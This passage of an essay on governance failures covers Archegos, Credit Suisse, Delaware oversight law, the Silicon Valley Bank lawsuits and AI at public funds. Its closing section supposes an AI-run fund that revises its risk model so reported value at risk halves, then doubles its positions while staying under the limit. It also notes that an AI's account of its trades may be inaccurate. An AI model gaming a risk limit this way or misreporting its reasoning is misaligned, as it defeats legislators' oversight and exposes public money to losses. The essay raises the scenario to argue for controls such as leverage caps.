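Speed explains part of the difference. Goldman was organizing large share sales by the morning of March 26. Credit Suisse took part in three of them and sold just over $3 billion of shares that day, but still held most of its position. That weekend it agreed with UBS and Nomura to sell their overlapping holdings gradually, while Goldman, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank declined to join. Investors in companies whose shares were sold later sued Goldman and Morgan Stanley, alleging that they had used advance warning of the collapse to sell shares, as described in Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit Limits Insider Trading Liability for Prime Brokers*. An appeal court rejected the claims in September 2025, partly because Archegos was not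 an insider of those companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025).

Higher margin can protect every bank, unlike selling first, which lowers the price for the banks that sell later. Archegos told Credit Suisse that its other banks charged 15% to 20% on swaps, and that Credit Suisse was the only one whose swap margin did not adjust. On March 23 Credit Suisse held $2.6 billion of margin against $27 billion of positions, an average of 9.6%. At 20% it would have held $5.4 billion and lost about half as much. The figures for the other banks come from Archegos, which is not a reliable source, and Nomura's loss suggests that not all of them were well protected.

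After the default, Credit Suisse moved 195 clients to dynamic margin in 90 days. It had moved four in the previous six months.

### Penalties and new guidance

Credit Suisse dismissed employees from both the business and the risk department, and imposed large financial penalties on several of them. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve Board (2023) announced a fine of $268.5 million for unsafe management of the risk from Archegos. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's British companies £87 million, about $119 million. Together the fines came to 7% of the loss, and UBS had to pay them because it had taken over Credit Suisse. The Swiss regulator, FINMA (2023), ordered that a control function assess the risks certain employees have taken before UBS sets their bonuses. This addresses the incentive that kept the margin low, although UBS already had such a rule.

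A New York jury convicted Hwang in 2024 of defrauding the banks and manipulating share prices, and he received an 18-year sentence. According to Law360's *USA v. HWANG*, he was serving that sentence in December 2025 and had asked the court to cancel his restitution order because the judge's clerk had accepted a job with a law firm that represents Morgan Stanley. The conviction supports the banks' complaint that Archegos lied to them, but it does little to excuse Credit Suisse, which knew the size of its own positions and the margin it held against them.

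In December 2024 the Basel Committee replaced the guidance on highly leveraged clients it had issued after LTCM. Under the new guidelines, banks should keep checking clients after accepting them, match margin to risk and measure exposure in several ways. Credit Suisse already measured its exposure to Archegos in several ways and had limits and a committee, so the guidelines will help only where someone has to act when a client breaks a limit.

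### The fall of Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse lasted two years after Archegos collapsed. In October 2022 customers withdrew over 100 billion Swiss francs after rumors about the bank spread online. A second run followed in March 2023, when several American banks failed and Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out investing more. On March 19 the Swiss authorities arranged an emergency takeover by UBS.

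The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's report, *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), attributes the crisis to years of mismanagement by the bank's board and executives. From 2012 to 2022 the bank lost a total of 32.3 billion francs and paid 31.7 billion in bonuses and other variable pay. Archegos cost roughly 5 billion francs, about 15% of the total loss. It probably harmed the bank's reputation more than its finances. In the same month Credit Suisse had to freeze funds, tied to the failed lender Greensill, that it had sold to clients. Its share price fell after the two scandals and never recovered. Archegos helped weaken the bank, but it was one of many causes and did not set off either run.

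FINMA had noticed many of Credit Suisse's problems. It wrote to the bank every year about its strategy, pay, risk controls and capital, and had to repeat some demands for several years, but rarely turned them into formal rulings. Between 2012 and 2022 it opened 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank, which had little lasting effect on the bank's behavior. Like the regulator, the bank's own credit risk department had kept sending warnings without using its strongest powers.

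FINMA also helped make the parent bank's reported capital misleading. In 2017 it let the parent report its capital without the effect of an upcoming change in how it had to value its subsidiaries. By the end of 2019 this exemption added 15.3 billion francs to the parent's reported capital, almost twice what FINMA had expected. Without it, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum, and FINMA might have had to order the bank to raise money while it still could. The inquiry found the exemption lawful but inappropriate.

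The Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) said it had found no misconduct by the authorities that caused the crisis. Its report reflects less well on the politicians who oversaw the regulator. After about 2015, Swiss politicians increasingly resisted stricter banking rules, and the government made concessions to the big banks against the advice of FINMA and the central bank. Political pressure on FINMA increased, and its chair, whose relations with the finance minister had deteriorated, resigned mid-term at the end of 2020.

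## Whether directors are liable for risks they missed, from 1996 to 2026

Shareholders and taxpayers bore most of the losses in these cases, and few directors paid anything themselves. Shareholders have often asked courts to make directors pay. Citigroup and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so the judges of its Court of Chancery have largely decided when a director is liable for a loss. They have almost never held a director liable if the director was honest and made some attempt to supervise. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, a federal judge in California applied a stricter rule to the bank's officers, the managers who work under the board.

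### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors who made a business decision were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed it would help the company. To overcome this presumption, a shareholder must show that the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent in reaching the decision. The judge examines how the directors decided rather than how the decision turned out. Chandler, who headed the court in 2009, quotes his predecessor William Allen's view that even a decision a judge finds "stupid" does not make directors liable if they used a rational process or were trying in good faith to serve the company.

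The rule exists mainly because directors would otherwise be too cautious. Suppose an investment has a 90% chance of gaining $1 billion and a 10% chance of losing $500 million. On average the company gains $850 million, and shareholders who own stock in many companies can easily bear the risk. But a sensible director who earns $300,000 a year from the board would vote no, because she would get almost none of the gain and could lose everything if a court awarded damages for the loss.

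Since 1986 Delaware has also let companies write into their charters that directors need not pay damages even for gross negligence. Citigroup had such a clause. These clauses don't cover disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders who sue over poor oversight usually have to prove bad faith.

### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

The business judgment rule protects decisions, but overseers often fail by not deciding anything. In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors need not set up a system to look for wrongdoing until they have some reason to suspect it. Allen revised this in 1996, in a case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid governments about $170 million to settle charges over its patient care business. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure an adequate reporting system exists. They would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of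 oversight, and he called such a claim possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

The Supreme Court adopted his standard in 2006 in *Stone v. Ritter*, a case about a bank that had paid around $50 million because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Shareholders must show either that the directors set up no reporting system at all, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, shareholders must also show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The bank's directors had a reporting system, and they won.

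This standard is lenient toward all four failures of oversight. A director who was not told about a risk is liable only if the board had no real reporting system. One who could not judge the risk, or who trusted a misleading figure from the company's officers or experts, normally has a defense. Even a director who knew about the risk and did not act is liable only for consciously disregarding a duty.

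### The Citigroup decision of February 24, 2009

Citigroup shareholders, including the pension funds of Montgomery County and the city of New Orleans, sued the company's directors in November 2007 over its losses on subprime mortgages. They sued on the company's behalf, so any damages would have gone to Citigroup. A board normally decides whether its company should sue. To sue without the board's approval, the shareholders had to give specific facts showing that most of its 13 members faced a substantial likelihood of personal liability and so could not fairly decide whether to sue.

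The shareholders' complaint listed "red flags" that the directors had allegedly ignored. These included a May 2005 newspaper column by the economist Paul Krugman on signs of a housing bubble, the lender Ameriquest's closure of all 229 of its retail offices in 2006, the bankruptcy of several other lenders, and the mass downgrades of July 2007. They also argued that Citigroup's directors should have been especially alert because the bank had paid about $120 million over its dealings with the energy company Enron.

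Chandler assumed that all these facts were true, as a judge must at that stage, and still dismissed the oversight claims. The board's audit and risk committee met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. The shareholders admitted that Citigroup had a system for monitoring risk, so they could not argue that it had none. They had to show that the directors consciously ignored the information it gave them. The red flags were almost all public news about a worsening market. None of them revealed wrongdoing inside Citigroup, and at most they were evidence of bad business decisions.

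He then distinguished business risk from illegality. Directors must have a system that would alert them to fraud or crime, because no company may choose to break the law. But a bank earns its return by taking risks, so it has to choose how much to take, and a judge looking back can rarely tell bad luck from bad judgment. Chandler added in a footnote that if directors had to pay for failing to foresee the crash, shareholders might also sue them for failing to profit from it.

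The plaintiffs stressed that most of the directors sat on the risk committee and counted as financial experts. Chandler ruled that expertise does not raise the standard. He also dismissed the claims that Citigroup had misled investors, because the complaint did not show that the directors had prepared the statements or knew they were false.

The only claim to survive concerned the package that the board approved when Charles Prince resigned as chief executive. It was worth $68 million, plus an office, an assistant and a car with a driver for up to five years. In return, Prince made promises, including not to compete with the bank. Chandler could not tell what these promises were worth, so he let the shareholders argue that the deal was "waste", an exchange so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would accept it. The package was less than 0.5% of the write-down that Citigroup announced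 two months later.

### The case for the ruling, and the case against it

Chandler was right to rule as he did on the complaint before him. A bank can't sell its mortgage holdings every time a columnist predicts a crash, because some columnist predicts one in most years. People who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how predictable it was, so a judge in 2009 was badly placed to decide what a director should have believed in 2006.

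The shareholders also filed their complaint before investigators had published the bank's internal e-mails and the presentation that split its exposure into three figures. That evidence might have helped their claims about misleading investors. It would probably not have saved the oversight claims, because a director who asks how the models failed is doing at least part of the job of oversight. But Chandler wrote that the outcome might have been different if the complaint had set out what each director did instead of accusing them as a group.

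The ruling's weakness is that it gives boards an incentive to know little. Suppose one board gets a weekly list of broken risk limits and another gets a quarterly slide with a single total. If both banks fail with the same loss, the second board has the stronger defense, because the first received warnings and did not act on them. Gentile and Christensen (2009, *In re Citigroup*) argue that deciding how detailed the monitoring should be is itself a business judgment. Their law firm defended Citigroup, but they seem to read the decision correctly. They suggest defining a red flag as information that gives the board an immediate and known duty to act. Bad news that builds up slowly would rarely qualify, although the danger in Orange County and at Archegos grew that way.

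Directors can be liable if their board has no reporting system, so complete ignorance does not protect them. They are safe from liability if they ask questions and respond sensibly to what they learn. The temptation to avoid learning about risks is therefore greatest for directors who suspect they would not act on bad news.

The line between risk and illegality is less clear for a bank than for most companies. Regulators can punish a bank for unsafe practices, as they punished JPMorgan after the London Whale trading losses, so excessive risk can itself break the law. The argument that liability would make directors too timid is also weaker for banks, because shareholders don't bear all of a bank's losses.

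### Delaware since 2009

Delaware judges have become more willing to hear oversight claims, but mostly about safety and misconduct. In 2015 contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a suit against the directors continue because the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety, the most important risk an ice cream maker faces. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. It later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem.

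More claims have survived recently. In September 2025 the court let a case proceed against former directors of the drug maker Teligent. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2025) treat this result as unusual in *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call*. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) describes another case, over sexual misconduct, that survived in January 2026. But in August 2026 the court dismissed a suit over the Boeing door plug that blew out in midair. Boeing's board had created a safety committee after two earlier crashes, and the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reads the ruling as confirming that directors must make a good-faith effort but need not be infallible.

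None of these suits was about a bad investment. The closest was a 2022 case about SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had broken into. The court dismissed it, partly because the directors had not let the company break any law.

*Marchand* might still matter for a fund, since investment risk is as central to a fund as food safety is to an ice cream maker. A board that received no reports on that risk could be held liable, but a short monthly summary would probably be enough to defeat the claim.

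The first full trial of a Caremark claim, against Blue Bell's directors, ended in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), the directors would very probably win, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court. Companies usually avoid such trials. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes that many other companies have had their insurers pay for a settlement, so even a successful claim may cost the directors nothing.

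### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies, and its deposits grew from roughly $50 billion in 2018 to almost $200 billion in 2021. More than 90% of that money was above the deposit insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. The bank put much of the money into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities. It carried close to $100 billion of these at cost, as Orange County had done, on the grounds that it would hold them to maturity. They yielded about 1.5%, so when short-term rates rose above 4%, $100 billion of them would have lost about $2.5 billion a year if the bank had paid market rates for its funding.

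The bank measured this danger with its economic value of equity (EVE), the present value of its assets minus the present value of its debts, including deposits. It set a limit on how far EVE could fall if interest rates moved. EVE depends heavily on how long the bank expects customers to leave their money in low-interest deposits.

For example, a bank might have $100 of bonds with a duration of 4 years and $90 of deposits with an assumed duration of 1 year. If rates rise by two percentage points, the bonds lose $8. The value of the deposit liability falls by $1.80, because the bank keeps its cheap funding for a while. The bank's economic value of equity (EVE) therefore falls from $10 to $3.80, a drop of 62%. If analysts instead assume a deposit duration of 3 years, the liability falls by $5.40 and EVE drops by only 26%, even though the bank owns the same bonds.

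Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, reviewed the bank's failure a year later and found the new assumption poorly supported. It reduced the measured risk without reducing the actual risk, much as JPMorgan's new model had done in 2012. Barr wrote that the bank had broken its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. Its managers also removed hedges against rising rates, and it had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022.

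Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on March 9, 2023, after it announced a loss on a sale of securities, and regulators closed it the next day. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later criticized the board for not holding the bank's managers to account, and said the managers had not given the board adequate information. He also blamed the Federal Reserve's own supervisors, who had 31 open findings against the bank and were slow to make it fix them.

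### Two lawsuits

The failure led to two separate cases involving the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks.

| | The parent company's trust against the FDIC | The FDIC against 17 former officers and directors |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff wants | $1.71 billion that the parent had deposited in its own bank | Billions of dollars in damages |
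| Main issue | Whether the parent owes the bank at least as much for mismanaging it | Whether the 17 people were grossly negligent or broke other duties |
| Latest main ruling | August 28, 2026: the FDIC keeps the money | October 23, 2025: the judge refuses to dismiss |
| Who would bear the cost | The bankrupt parent's creditors | The defendants or their insurers |

The FDIC's board approved a suit against six former officers and 11 former directors of Silicon Valley Bank in late 2024 (National Law Review, *As Predicted, Silicon Valley Bank Failure Will Test Fiduciary Duties*, 2025), and the agency filed it in January 2025. In October 2025, Judge Noël Wise found the allegations of mismanagement detailed enough for the case to proceed (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure*, 2025). She did not rule on whether the allegations were true. Investors are separately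 suing former officers and directors, the underwriters and the auditor, KPMG, for securities fraud.

The parent's case has gone further. In February 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman held in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting FDIC’s Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that California's business judgment rule protects directors but not officers, who are liable for ordinary negligence. The state's statute refers only to people performing "the duties of a director", and the courts that had considered the point had all reached the same conclusion. The trust argued that California's highest court would follow Delaware, which it said had recently given officers similar protection. Freeman rejected that argument as "a bridge too far".

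### What Judge Freeman found after the trial

Freeman heard the case without a jury and issued a 206-page opinion on August 28, 2026. Legge's *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit* describes it in detail. Freeman compared the officers with an "ordinarily prudent banker". In the first three quarters of 2021, they had bought $32.7 billion of long-term securities while the bank was already over its EVE limit. The FDIC's expert calculated that these purchases lost the bank at least $4.52 billion, or 14% of the price. Ending the hedges cost about $636 million more. In December 2022 the bank also paid its parent a $294 million dividend, when by the expert's estimate it had only $303 million of equity left. These sums total about $5.45 billion, more than three times the $1.71 billion that the trust was claiming.

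The officers said they had doubted the accuracy of the EVE model. Freeman found the doubts baseless and called them a pretext for ignoring the limit. The officers had never produced the plan to reduce risk that the bank's policy required after a breach. They also said they had relied on outside advisers, including the investment firm BlackRock. Freeman found that they had repeatedly acted against the advice and had hired the advisers to make their decisions look legitimate.

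*FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* (Stempel, 2026) reports her conclusion that the chief financial officer, the treasurer and others were negligent and that the board encouraged them. The finance, risk and pay committees knew that the bank was over its limit and did not challenge the managers. The pay committee rewarded short-term profit, and the chief financial officer received a record cash bonus of about $1.4 million for 2021. This is consistent with Barr's account if the committees knew about the breach but managers had not told the full board how serious the danger was.

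The trust argued that nobody could have foreseen such a steep rise in rates or such a fast run. That argument has some merit, since in March 2021 most Federal Reserve officials expected to keep rates near zero through 2023. But a risk limit exists so that a bank can survive when forecasts are wrong, and Freeman could check whether the officers had kept to the bank's own rules without deciding what they should have predicted. On the first day of the trial, the former chief financial officer conceded that the bank had taken "excessive risks" by its own definition, according to Law360's *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*. Freeman's ruling is therefore much harder to criticize as hindsight than a ruling against Citigroup's directors would have been.

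Delaware law treats such rules differently. Chandler wrote that a company's internal oversight documents set an "aspirational standard", which does not determine whether directors are liable. His practical reason was that companies might write vaguer rules if courts could use them as evidence. Under Freeman's approach, a bank could protect its officers by setting loose limits or none. Bank regulators can prevent this by insisting on strict limits, but many public funds have no such regulator.

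No individual was a defendant in the case, so the parent's creditors lost the money and the executives paid nothing. Freeman did not find the directors grossly negligent for approving the dividend, and the FDIC chose not to argue that the misconduct had caused the bank to fail. When Freeman ruled, an appeal was pending in New York over whether the FDIC's claims had survived the parent's bankruptcy. If the trust wins that appeal, Freeman's decision could lose much of its effect.

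### When the overseers are legislators

Courts have even less power over a legislature that oversees a public fund. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from suits over what they say and how they vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court extended similar protection to state legislators in 1951 and local ones in 1998. Like the business judgment rule, this protection is meant to keep fear of being sued from deciding how someone votes. Voters are supposed to punish officials instead, though Orange County voters re-elected their treasurer months before the county's bankruptcy.

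Legislative immunity may not cover a politician who sits on a fund's board and approves its investments, because that work is closer to administration than to legislating. The immunity also did not stop the SEC from finding fault with Orange County's supervisors over the sale of the county's notes.

A legislature can still make other people liable. It could write risk limits into law and hold the fund's managers liable for ordinary negligence, as California does with a company's officers. Where software picks the investments, the law would have to name a person responsible for it. The fund could also sue the firms that sold or rated its investments, as the Australian councils did successfully. Suing the fund itself would achieve little, because the damages would also come from public money.

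Lawsuits also bring out facts. Silicon Valley Bank's former chief executive acknowledged at the trial that he had sold nearly $30 million of shares while regulators were downgrading the bank's risk management, according to Law360's *SVB's CEO Was Paid Millions As Risk Rating Slid, Judge Told*. But he testified more than three years after the bank failed, and Blue Bell's directors went to trial eleven years after the outbreak. Few managers could repay even 1% of a multibillion-dollar loss. To prevent such a loss, legislators need the list of broken limits while the fund still has time to sell.

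## Public funds that use AI in 2025 and 2026, and who checks them

In 2026 all staff at Norway's oil fund used AI every day, but people still made the investment decisions. Kazakhstan's state holding company had given an AI system a vote on its board, though there is little sign that the vote has changed anything.

### Norway: 680 people with AI tools

Norway's fund invests the country's oil and gas revenue. At the end of 2025 it was worth more than 21 trillion kroner, or over $2 trillion. A division of Norges Bank, the country's central bank, manages the fund with 680 employees, which is about $3 billion per employee.

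In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, the division's chief executive, Tangen (2026), told parliament's finance committee that every employee used AI daily and more than half wrote code. Portfolio managers use AI to analyze more data, and lawyers use it to get through cases faster. The fund uses Anthropic's model Claude for research and for screening companies. Its officials said in March 2026 that AI agents would eventually make limited decisions but were not doing so yet.

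Screening gives AI some influence even if it can't trade. The fund now monitors its whole portfolio in most of the world's languages, partly to find companies with links to war and conflict. If the software misses such a link, the staff may never look at that company.

The benefits are hard to measure. Tangen reported a productivity gain of more than 20%, but this figure comes from a survey in which employees described their own use. He also said that the fund had cut its trading costs by 30%, or 4.8 billion kroner, between 2023 and 2025, with AI as one of several causes. In 2025 the fund's return was 0.28 percentage points below its benchmark index, which cost it more than 50 billion kroner. Tangen mainly blamed real estate, so the shortfall is weak evidence of whether AI helped.

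The finance ministry chooses the index, and the fund has to follow it closely, which limits the damage that a bad recommendation from a person or software could do. But the index has become heavily weighted toward technology. Ten companies, seven of them American technology firms, made up 21.3% of the fund's shares at the end of 2025, a concentration that Tangen called unprecedented for the fund. If all ten halved in value, the fund's share portfolio would lose about 11%, even if no AI system had made a mistake.

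### Norway's chain of oversight

Parliament supervises the fund's managers indirectly. The finance ministry sets the fund's mandate. Norges Bank's Executive Board is responsible for the management, adds its own risk limits and appoints the chief executive. Parliament appoints a separate Supervisory Council to check the Executive Board's control of the Bank. The Council receives the minutes of every Executive Board meeting, approves the accounts, chooses the external auditor and reports to parliament at least once a year. It also hires consultants for subjects it can't examine itself, such as climate risk.

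Norges Bank's Supervisory Council explains in its *Report for 2025* (2026) that it supervises the processes and documents behind the Executive Board's use of discretion, but not the use of discretion itself. American judges similarly examine how directors reached a decision, not whether it was wise. The Council's limit is sensible for a part-time body, which would probably not pick investments better than the managers do. But if an AI agent lost money on a trade, the Council could ask who had authorized the agent and whether anyone had tested it, though probably not whether the trade was a reasonable risk.

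So far the Council knows about the fund's AI mainly from the fund's managers. The managers rate the risk from AI as moderate, with considerable uncertainty, and are most concerned about data quality, software development and dependence on outside suppliers. Council members have asked whether the fund is at the forefront of AI use and how it assesses the risks, and the Council's permanent committee has requested a presentation. The Council's three reviews for 2026 cover whistleblowing, costs, and external managers and outsourcing. None is specifically about AI, though the last could include AI suppliers.

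As part of its 2025 supervision, the Council had the consulting firm Advisense review how the Executive Board governs IT. Advisense found the structure sound but thought the fund's management reports lacked the detail the Executive Board needed to follow progress toward its strategic goals. The criticism concerned strategy and IT projects, not investment risk. The Executive Board replied that it would keep reviewing whether it needed better reporting. It had also recently cut details from its reports on operational risk so that the biggest risks would stand out. Cutting details is a reasonable response to overlong board papers, but it depends on the managers knowing which risks are the biggest.

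The Executive Board also said that the fund now improves its IT systems continuously instead of running IT mainly as separate projects. This could make a change in the role of AI harder to notice. A board may never get to vote on letting software trade if the software takes over the work gradually rather than through a single project.

A dispute over investments in Israel shows how this might happen. In 2024 a consultant told the Council that the Bank was following its ethical rules. In the autumn of 2025 the Council asked why nobody had mentioned during that review that the managers apparently had more freedom to sell shares because of risk than it had understood. The Bank answered that its rules had not changed and that its recent decisions fell within them, but admitted that it could have communicated better. Managers could similarly give AI agents more to do under a mandate that the finance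 ministry had written with people in mind.

### SKAI, a board member in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna is more a holding company than an investment portfolio. It controls Kazakhstan's largest oil, uranium, railway and power companies. The president put its assets at $96 billion in December 2026. The government owns all of it, and the prime minister chairs the board.

In *First in the Region* (2025), Samruk-Kazyna announced an "independent" digital board member with voting rights. The system, SKAI, uses a Kazakh language model and draws on internal rules and the board's decisions since 2008. It joined the board on September 26, 2025, a day after a human director left.

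SKAI attended its first meeting that October. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that the group's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge. An analyst could have calculated this with a spreadsheet. One of the accompanying figures also looks wrong, because the government's account gives 414 contracts with 516 producers for the previous year, and 516 producers would normally need at least 516 contracts. A typist may have made the error rather than SKAI, but any director could have asked about it.

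By the time of Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, SKAI had taken part in six board meetings. The board dealt with 79 matters in 21 meetings in 2025, so at that rate six meetings would have covered more than 20. The report doesn't show how SKAI voted on any of them, and nobody else seems to have reported a vote that SKAI cast or changed. A government account of an August 2026 board meeting, in Kazpravda.kz's *Олжас Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026), gives new figures for domestic purchases but doesn't mention SKAI.

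SKAI's vote would rarely matter, because the board had six other members when it joined. If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, SKAI could change the result only when those six split three to three. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would still make the decisions and would also write SKAI's instructions, which he expected to stay secret. Software specialists told the same outlet that the appointment was "a publicity stunt", though one thought the system could be useful if it had well-organized data. A Hong Kong investment company had already given an algorithm a vote on its investments in 2014.

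SKAI's independence is also doubtful, because it runs on a supercomputer that belongs to Kazakhtelecom, a company in Samruk-Kazyna's portfolio. A human director whose office and files belonged to Kazakhtelecom would have to declare a conflict of interest before voting on that company. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including SKAI, and the four directors it labels independent are all people.

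Nurlan Zhakupov, the executive who introduced SKAI as a "quantum leap", sat on the board with it. In November 2026 Kazakhstan's security service detained him on suspicion of a corruption-related offense, according to *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026). Nobody appears to have connected SKAI with the case, and an arrest does not prove guilt. But the fund had promised that SKAI would make its governance more transparent, and SKAI would struggle to find information that managers leave out of the documents they upload. On December 1 President Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency" and alleged widespread corruption going back to earlier managements. SKAI works mainly from the fund's own records from those years. Tokayev nevertheless wants more AI in the fund as part of the next reform, according to Ак Жайык's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына»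 проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*.

### What Australia's regulator found

The best evidence on whether boards can supervise AI comes from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees banks, insurers and the trustees of superannuation funds, Australia's workplace pensions. In late 2025 it examined some of the largest firms of each kind. It published the results in April 2026 in a letter to the whole industry, without naming the firms or giving their number (APRA, 2026).

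Every firm was using AI, and many were trying or introducing it in software engineering, insurance claims, loan applications, fraud detection and customer service. APRA did not list choosing investments as one of these uses, so its findings concern the boards and their staff more than AI-run portfolios.

The boards were keen on the benefits, but many did not yet have the technical knowledge to challenge managers about the risks. They relied too much on suppliers' presentations and summaries and did not look closely enough at dangers such as unpredictable model behavior. Orange County's treasurer had also learned about his investments largely from the firm that sold them to him.

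Boards would normally ask internal audit and risk departments for a second opinion, but APRA found that many of these departments also lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, especially where it acted as an agent, made decisions automatically or wrote code. Their checks often came after the firm had started using the system. They also tended to test a sample at one point in time, which suits a fixed procedure better than a model whose behavior can change. If an auditor tests a system in January and the supplier updates it in March, the January result may no longer apply, and few firms monitored their systems continuously enough to notice such a change.

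Some firms depended on one supplier for several uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace it. Contracts often gave them no clear right to audit the system or to be told when the model changed. Firms also had trouble controlling what AI agents could access, because they had designed their access controls for people.

Norway's fund manages and reports AI risks in the same way as its other operational risks. This sounds like the tendency APRA criticized, treating AI as "just another technology", but the fund's managers have at least identified some dangers specific to AI, and using an existing reporting system is better than having none.

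APRA now expects boards to understand AI well enough to set strategy and challenge managers, and to decide in advance what should trigger action when a system does not work as expected. It also expects firms to keep a list of their AI systems, make someone responsible for each, involve people in high-risk decisions and have a fallback for critical operations. APRA said that existing rules already cover AI and that it would take enforcement action where appropriate.

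The letter is limited evidence because APRA wrote "many" and "few" without giving counts and did not link any of the weaknesses to a loss. APRA also chose large firms, which can afford more specialists than most. Smaller firms may be less prepared, or may use less AI.

### American guidance that leaves out the newest AI

On April 17, 2026, American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk that had been in force during the London Whale losses. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, still covers how banks should develop, test, monitor and govern their models. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI, which produces text or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

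The document therefore gives banks guidance on checking conventional statistical models that estimate possible losses, but not on checking AI agents that do the same job. The regulators also excluded simple arithmetic, such as that found in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's faulty 2012 model would still count as a model because it rested on statistical theory, even though the mistake in it was simple arithmetic.

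Leaving AI out may matter less than it seems, because the guidance is not enforceable. The regulators say they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. They expect it to be most useful to banks with more than $30 billion of assets, and it does not apply to public funds. The older guidance did not prevent the London Whale losses, even though JPMorgan had a group that reviewed its models.

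APRA set general expectations, such as a list of systems and a person responsible for each, which should last longer than any one model. The argument for waiting applies more to detailed rules for AI agents, which could have been out of date by the end of 2026 if written early that year. The American regulators promised to ask "in the near future" for information on how banks use AI, including agents, a step that comes before any new rules. A legislature that wants standards for its own fund would therefore do better to start from APRA's.

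### Which of the four failures have appeared

The clearest of the four failures so far is that overseers hear about a risk but cannot judge it. APRA found this weakness in many boards and in their auditors, so it is harder to fix by asking for a second opinion. The weakness could lead to a loss, but this is not a case where it did.

Some overseers also appear to have been told too little or too late. Norway's Supervisory Council learned late how much freedom the managers had to sell shares, and Advisense thought the Executive Board was getting too little detail. Neither case involved hidden investment losses.

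There is little evidence of misleading measures. APRA objected to boards' reliance on suppliers' presentations but did not say the presentations were false. The Norwegian managers' "moderate" rating comes with an open admission of uncertainty, and would become misleading only if parliament received the rating without that admission. None of these overseers has publicly examined the separate question of how accurately AI systems report on their own work.

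These documents also do not show an overseer who knew of a serious danger from AI and did nothing. The American regulators openly postponed the subject, and APRA has threatened enforcement. At Credit Suisse and JPMorgan, such inaction became visible only after a limit had been broken and managers had to choose between the limit and the profit. Neither Norway's fund nor Samruk-Kazyna has reported an AI system breaking a risk limit, so their overseers have not yet faced that choice.

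## Which past controls would work on an AI-run portfolio

Suppose a legislature owns a $1 trillion fund in which AI systems choose every investment, and no human staff can audit their choices. Legislators can still set rules, demand reports and hire outsiders, as earlier overseers could. The controls most likely to work are the ones that don't require anyone to understand the investments.

After most of the earlier losses, investigators could question someone who had been there, such as Citigroup's Charles Prince or Silicon Valley Bank's former finance chief, who both testified. An AI can also answer questions fluently, but its answer may not accurately explain why it made a trade. Outsiders are also less likely to contradict it. JPMorgan's trading partners disputed its prices in 2012 because their collateral depended on those prices, but a fund that borrows little and owns many unlisted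 assets has few lenders or market prices to expose a mistake.

### Twice the portfolio under the same limit

Suppose the legislature limits the fund's one-day value at risk (VaR) at 95% to $20 billion. The fund has no debt, and its risk model puts the daily standard deviation of its $1 trillion of investments at 1.2%:

VaR = 1.65 × 1.2% × $1 trillion = $19.8 billion

After a quiet year the AI revises the model and puts the standard deviation at 0.6%. Reported VaR halves to $9.9 billion without a single sale. The AI then borrows $1 trillion and doubles every position:

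VaR = 1.65 × 0.6% × $2 trillion = $19.8 billion

The fund is still within its limit. But if the old estimate was right, its VaR is really $39.6 billion. A 30% fall in prices would now cost $600 billion (60% of the public's money) instead of $300 billion.

A leverage cap of 1.2 to 1 would have stopped the purchases at $1.2 trillion. The same 30% fall would then cost $360 billion. The cap doesn't depend on an estimate of risk, so it applies whichever estimate is right. Enforcing it requires only a reliable list of positions, which should come from the custodian, the separate bank that holds the fund's securities and settles its trades.

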